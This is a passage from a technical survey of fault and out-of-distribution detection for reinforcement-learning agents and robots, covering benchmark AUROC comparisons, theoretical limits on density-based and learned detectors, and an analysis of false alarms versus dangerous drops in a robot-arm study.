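| Breakout, action-conditioned dynamics | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, ACTI's advantage over PEDM nearly disappears. PEDM averages 0.796 and ACTI 0.791 across the four additional faults on LunarLander, including correlation break. PEDM also clearly beats the single forward model on most of these faults, for example by 0.10 on LunarLander's dynamics scaling. PEDM's more elaborate model therefore seems more useful for detecting changed physics than the near-tie in the main ranking suggests.

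PEDM's result for dynamics scaling on LunarLander also fits the earlier benchmark. Its AUROC is 0.790 with the ten new policies, compared with an average of 0.791 over the earlier sweep's five severities. The severities aren't identical, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that the earlier result didn't depend on an unusual policy.

Using actions raises ACTI's average AUROC by only 0.010, but the gain is much larger for delayed observations on LunarLander, where ACTI reaches 0.68 and the state-only version is close to chance at 0.52. The actions help ACTI detect the delay. In Breakout, the state-only version does as well as ACTI on action-conditioned dynamics, with an AUROC of 0.90, so ACTI's large lead over PEDM on that fault doesn't come from its use of actions.

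All these faults began abruptly, one third of the way through a simulated run. The five levels came from a single pilot policy, and each level is relative to the largest effect of that fault. A "20%" fault can therefore be much easier to detect in one environment than in another, and none of the levels corresponds to a known amount of wear on a real machine.

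## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Comparing scores at matched timesteps removes the effect of score drift from a benchmark, and capacity-matched controls show which part of a detector improves its results. A detector that scores well under both may still perform poorly on a working robot. The robot's ordinary behaviour may never expose the fault, or the fault may be unlike any injected in the benchmark. Density scores also depend on the choice of coordinates, and the detector may raise an alarm about a harmless change.

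### Faults that the policy never touches

Sontakke and colleagues argued for active experiments because an agent can miss a change that its policy never explores. This argument has an exact form. Let $P$ be the distribution of everything the detector receives during a run in the training environment, and $Q$ the same for the changed environment. A detector with a fixed threshold raises an alarm on some set $A$ of possible recordings, so its false-positive rate is $P(A)$ and its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set:

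$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)|.$$

Since $A$ is one of these sets,

$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = Q(A) - P(A) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The bound applies to every score, even one computed with perfect knowledge of both environments. If the policy never reaches a state and action where the environments differ, $P$ and $Q$ are the same, so the distance between them is zero and the detector flags faulty runs exactly as often as clean ones.

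Suppose a robot's third finger has a broken motor, and the policy uses that finger in 10% of runs. The normal and faulty environments behave identically until the finger first moves. With the same random numbers in both, the recordings would differ in at most 10% of runs, so the total variation distance $V$ between them is at most 0.1. A passive detector with a false-positive rate of 5% can therefore catch at most 15% of faulty runs. Because the ROC curve lies at most $V = 0.1$ above the diagonal, the AUROC is at most $\tfrac12 + V - \tfrac12 V^2$, or 0.595.

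Observing more runs helps only if the policy sometimes uses the finger. If it does so in 10% of runs, the chance of at least one use in 20 independent runs is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and the upper limit on the detection rate rises from 15% to 93%.

A fault can also be hard to detect because its effect is small. Suppose a block normally slides 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a fault increases the mean to 1.2. For a single slide, the distance between the clean and faulty distributions is 0.38. At a 5% false positive rate, the bound allows a detection rate of 43%, but the best possible test achieves only 26%. The detection and false positive rates differ by the full 0.38 only at a threshold of 1.1, which catches 69% of faulty slides and flags 31% of clean ones.

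A detector's benchmark score depends on what information the detector receives. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (the 2026 follow-up) changes only the rewards in one check. None of its fifteen detectors receives rewards, so their scores stayed exactly the same. A control version of CUSUM that did receive rewards rose from an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

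Benchmarks also tend to favour visible faults. The follow-up screened out action-conditioned faults whose trigger was rare in clean runs. During testing, its policies for discrete tasks took random actions 5% of the time. On LunarLander, this adds about 17 random actions after the fault begins, or roughly four for each engine command if the choice is uniform. A deployed policy without this randomness might never fire one of the engines, in which case a fault in that engine would be easier to detect in the benchmark than in use.

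Active testing avoids the limit by changing the policy. If the robot moves its third finger at the start of every run, the chance of exposing the fault rises from 10% to 100%, and detection depends only on how clearly one movement shows the damage. But a test that drops a block once in 1,000 attempts would drop about nine blocks a year if the robot ran it every hour. The detector also needs clean recordings of the test movement, or it may flag the test as an anomaly. A fixed list of movements covers only the parts that its designers thought to check.

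### Density depends on the coordinates

Let $x$ be the speed of a robot's finger as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose that speeds in training have density $2x$ between 0 and 1. The density is 0.2 at a speed of 0.1 and 1.8 at a speed of 0.9, so a density score rates the slower speed as far more unusual.

Now suppose the robot records kinetic energy instead, which is proportional to $u = x^2$. The new density is the old one divided by how much the transformation stretches the axis at that point:

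$$p_U(u) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|du/dx|} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1.$$

Every energy is equally common, so slow and fast movements now get the same density score. Using $x^4$ as the coordinate reverses the ranking.

| Speed $x$ | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

All three columns describe the same movements, and the densities are exact, so more data or a better network wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A change of units doesn't change the ranking because it divides every density by the same constant. A transformation can change the ranking only if it stretches some parts of the axis more than others, as squaring does.

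Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove a much more general result. For any density that is positive everywhere on a convex space, and almost any ranking of the points, some continuous and reversible change of coordinates makes the new density follow that ranking. Changing a single coordinate is enough. They argue that with unlimited data, a sound method should classify a point the same way in all such coordinate systems, since a reversible change loses no information.

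In one example, nearly all of an image's pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a colour range 1,000 times larger than the white pixels are, so both have the same density. A density score with a suitable threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see, while most people would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies.

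Mapping the data to a familiar distribution doesn't solve the problem either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This matters for logpZO, which Xu and colleagues used on robots. The score transforms observations into Gaussian noise and measures their distance from the centre. The Gaussian shape alone doesn't determine which observations end up near the centre, so the score's good results on robots must also depend on the particular transformation the network learned.

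One objection is that real anomalies often lie outside the range of the training data. If a joint has never turned past 90 degrees, a reading of 150 degrees has zero density, and it still has zero density after any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. This answers the mathematical objection, but an extreme reading may still be easy to detect in any coordinates an engineer would plausibly use. Le Lan and Dinh also accept that people rarely choose features to mislead a detector. The theorem shows that density scores are not guaranteed to work in general, but they can still work well on a particular robot, as kernel density estimation did on LunarLander's stuck actuator.

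Researchers can address this limit by justifying their choice of features. If the concern is collision damage, energy may be a better coordinate than speed, because damage depends on energy. Researchers can also rerun a density score with several reasonable sets of features and report how much the ranking changes. The follow-up's Breakout results all use a single random projection of the images, and another projection could favour a different detector.

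Another option is to divide the training density by a background density that represents anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If anomalous speeds are uniform between 0 and 1, the ratio at speed $x$ is $2x$ whether the robot records speed or energy. The KL divergence in the 2021 two-model baseline is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, provided both models are accurate, because it averages the logarithm of a ratio. But choosing a background density requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like.

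### Faults that nobody listed

Detectors that learn only from normal data have a more basic difficulty, because those data contain no information about which fault will occur. Suppose normal slide lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those under fault A between 0 and 0.5, and those under fault B between 0.5 and 1. A score that is higher for shorter slides has an AUROC of 0.75 against fault A and 0.25 against fault B. Any score's AUROC averages 0.5 over the two faults, because an equal mixture of A and B has the same distribution as normal slides.

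*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when a detector can succeed despite this. An algorithm trains only on normal examples and must then classify a mixture of normal and anomalous ones. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible within a chosen family of detectors. The same guaranteed rate of improvement must hold for every combination of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

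The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves that if all combinations are allowed, this is impossible for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The difficulty comes from overlap, as with the two faults above. The result also holds for AUC, so avoiding a threshold doesn't help.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can fail even when normal and anomalous data never overlap and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and a finite value is normally enough for supervised learning. They also show that, without overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

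If the number of possible inputs is finite, a detector can in principle memorise every normal one and flag the rest, but this has little practical value for a robot. If a computer stores each of LunarLander's eight readings in 32 bits, there are up to $2^{256}$ possible states, or about $10^{77}$. No recording could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so the detector has to guess which unseen states are normal.

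Fang and colleagues also prove that when there are finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. For each normal distribution, a single detector must come close to the lowest possible error on normal data and, at the same time, on every anomalous distribution considered. No detector can meet this condition for faults A and B, because the best way to catch them is to flag everything, which rejects all normal slides. If every fault made the block slide further than 1, a detector that flags slides above 1 would meet it.

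*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one rate of improvement cover all cases. This makes detection learnable in some additional cases, but it can still be impossible when normal and anomalous data do not overlap. The paper also extends the No Free Lunch theorem (no learning algorithm does well on every problem) to OOD detection.

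These theorems describe the worst case, including contrived anomalies that physics would prevent in a real robot. They also assume that training examples are independent, but consecutive steps of a run depend on each other. The theorems are consistent with PEDM's average AUROC of 0.917 in the follow-up, but they mean that this number depends on which faults were tested.

The 95% interval for that average runs from 0.914 to 0.921. It reflects variation among the ten policies per environment, with the four faults held fixed. Replacing a fault of average difficulty with one on which PEDM scores 0.60 would lower the average by about 0.08, far more than the width of the interval. Such differences are realistic, since DEXTER averaged 0.905 on the main four faults but scored between 0.51 and 0.89 across the fifteen other combinations of fault and environment, which are outside the main ranking.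 None of the tests combined two faults.

Researchers can also unintentionally fit a detector to a public list of faults. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a detector, and chance makes their measured AUROCs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 20 will score about 0.019 above average, nearly twice the measured benefit of giving ACTI the actions.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing on held-out families of anomalies as the best defence. A team might develop a detector using only sensor faults, fix its design and thresholds, and then test it on actuator faults. Tuning on weak noise and testing on stronger noise would be a much easier test, because both probably affect the same features.

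Held-out families make it harder to tune a detector to the test, but a benchmark designer still chose them, and there are few of them. If a detector passed all nine of a set of families drawn at random from all possible families, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would still extend down to about 66%. Even this figure is optimistic, because the families in a benchmark aren't a random sample. Repair logs from real machines would be a useful source of further families, since the faults they record don't depend on what a benchmark designer thought of.

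### Alarms about harmless changes

The follow-up's alarm rate of about 5% per clean step means about 50 false alarms in a clean episode of 1,000 steps. A robot that acts 50 times per second would finish that episode in 20 seconds. The alarms often come in runs, so an operator might receive fewer separate warnings, but still far too many.

If steps were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of these episodes would require a per-step rate of about 0.005%, roughly 1,000 times lower. Conformal calibration on whole runs can set a threshold that meets this limit without assuming independent steps. Calibration doesn't determine whether an alarm matters, because a detector can correctly report a new environment in which the robot is safe.

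In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this difference directly. They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box to a target, then ran the same policy for 100 episodes in each of five changed environments. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

| Environment | Episodes that reached the target | Dangerous episodes | Drops preventable by stopping |
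|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 |

With the heavy box, the successful and dangerous episodes add up to 112, so the robot both dropped the box and reached the target in at least 12 episodes. Success therefore doesn't imply safety, and a detector based only on loss of reward could miss these drops.

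The study compared PEDM with a nearest-neighbour detector and a recurrent predictor. When every step in a changed environment counted as anomalous, all three did fairly well, each with an average AUROC of about 0.90.

Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarm came early enough to prevent the drop. They replayed each dangerous episode and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop about 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of clean scores.

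Averaged over the five environments, PEDM gave a timely warning in 65% of dangerous episodes and raised an alarm in 81% of episodes without danger. The figures were 52% and 85% for the nearest-neighbour detector, and 55% and 84% for the recurrent predictor. At face value, alarms were more common when nothing dangerous happened.

The published percentages fit whole numbers of episodes only if the detection rate's denominator includes drops that stopping couldn't have prevented. Even a perfect detector would then score only 40% for the moving box. If we convert the percentages back into counts and leave out those drops, PEDM gave timely warnings for 122 of 151 preventable drops, or 81%.

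The same conversion shows that the "false alarms" come from changed environments in which no dangerous drop occurred. PEDM flagged 227 of these 302 episodes, or 75%. Those alarms correctly detected that the environment had changed, and a perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 302. Because PEDM flagged 75% of harmless episodes and 81% of preventable drops, its alarm was a poor indicator of whether the robot was about to drop something.

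This problem is worse when changes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs take place in a changed environment, and the detector flags 90 of those 100. In the study, about 40% of episodes in the changed environments were dangerous. If the detector flags dangerous and harmless changes equally often, about 36 of the 90 alarms precede a dangerous event. The table adds the false alarms from the 9,900 clean runs.

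| False alarms per clean run | Total alarms | Alarms in a changed environment | Alarms before a dangerous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 585 | 15% | 6% |
| 1% | 189 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 36% |
| 0% | 90 | 100% | 40% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps a lot at first, but the last column cannot exceed 40%, because the detector only detects novelty and most of these new environments are harmless. Exceeding that limit requires information about consequences, such as the failures that Farid and colleagues' performance test counts, or a model that predicts whether the box will fall.

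Whether a 6% chance of danger justifies stopping depends on how much worse an accident is than a stop. In the first row, the operator stops the robot 585 times to prevent at most 36 accidents, or about 16 stops per accident. This is sensible if an accident is more than 16 times as bad as a stop. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the operator makes only about 3 stops per accident. The calculation assumes that operators respond to every alarm, but they can learn to ignore a detector that often raises false alarms.

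The calculation also holds only if stopping the arm prevents the drop. Stopping would have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box, so most of the others needed a better response. Haider and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating the detector, its threshold and the fallback controller together. For a mild alarm, the robot might slow down or ask for help, which disrupts the task less than a full stop and leaves more time to check whether the change is dangerous.
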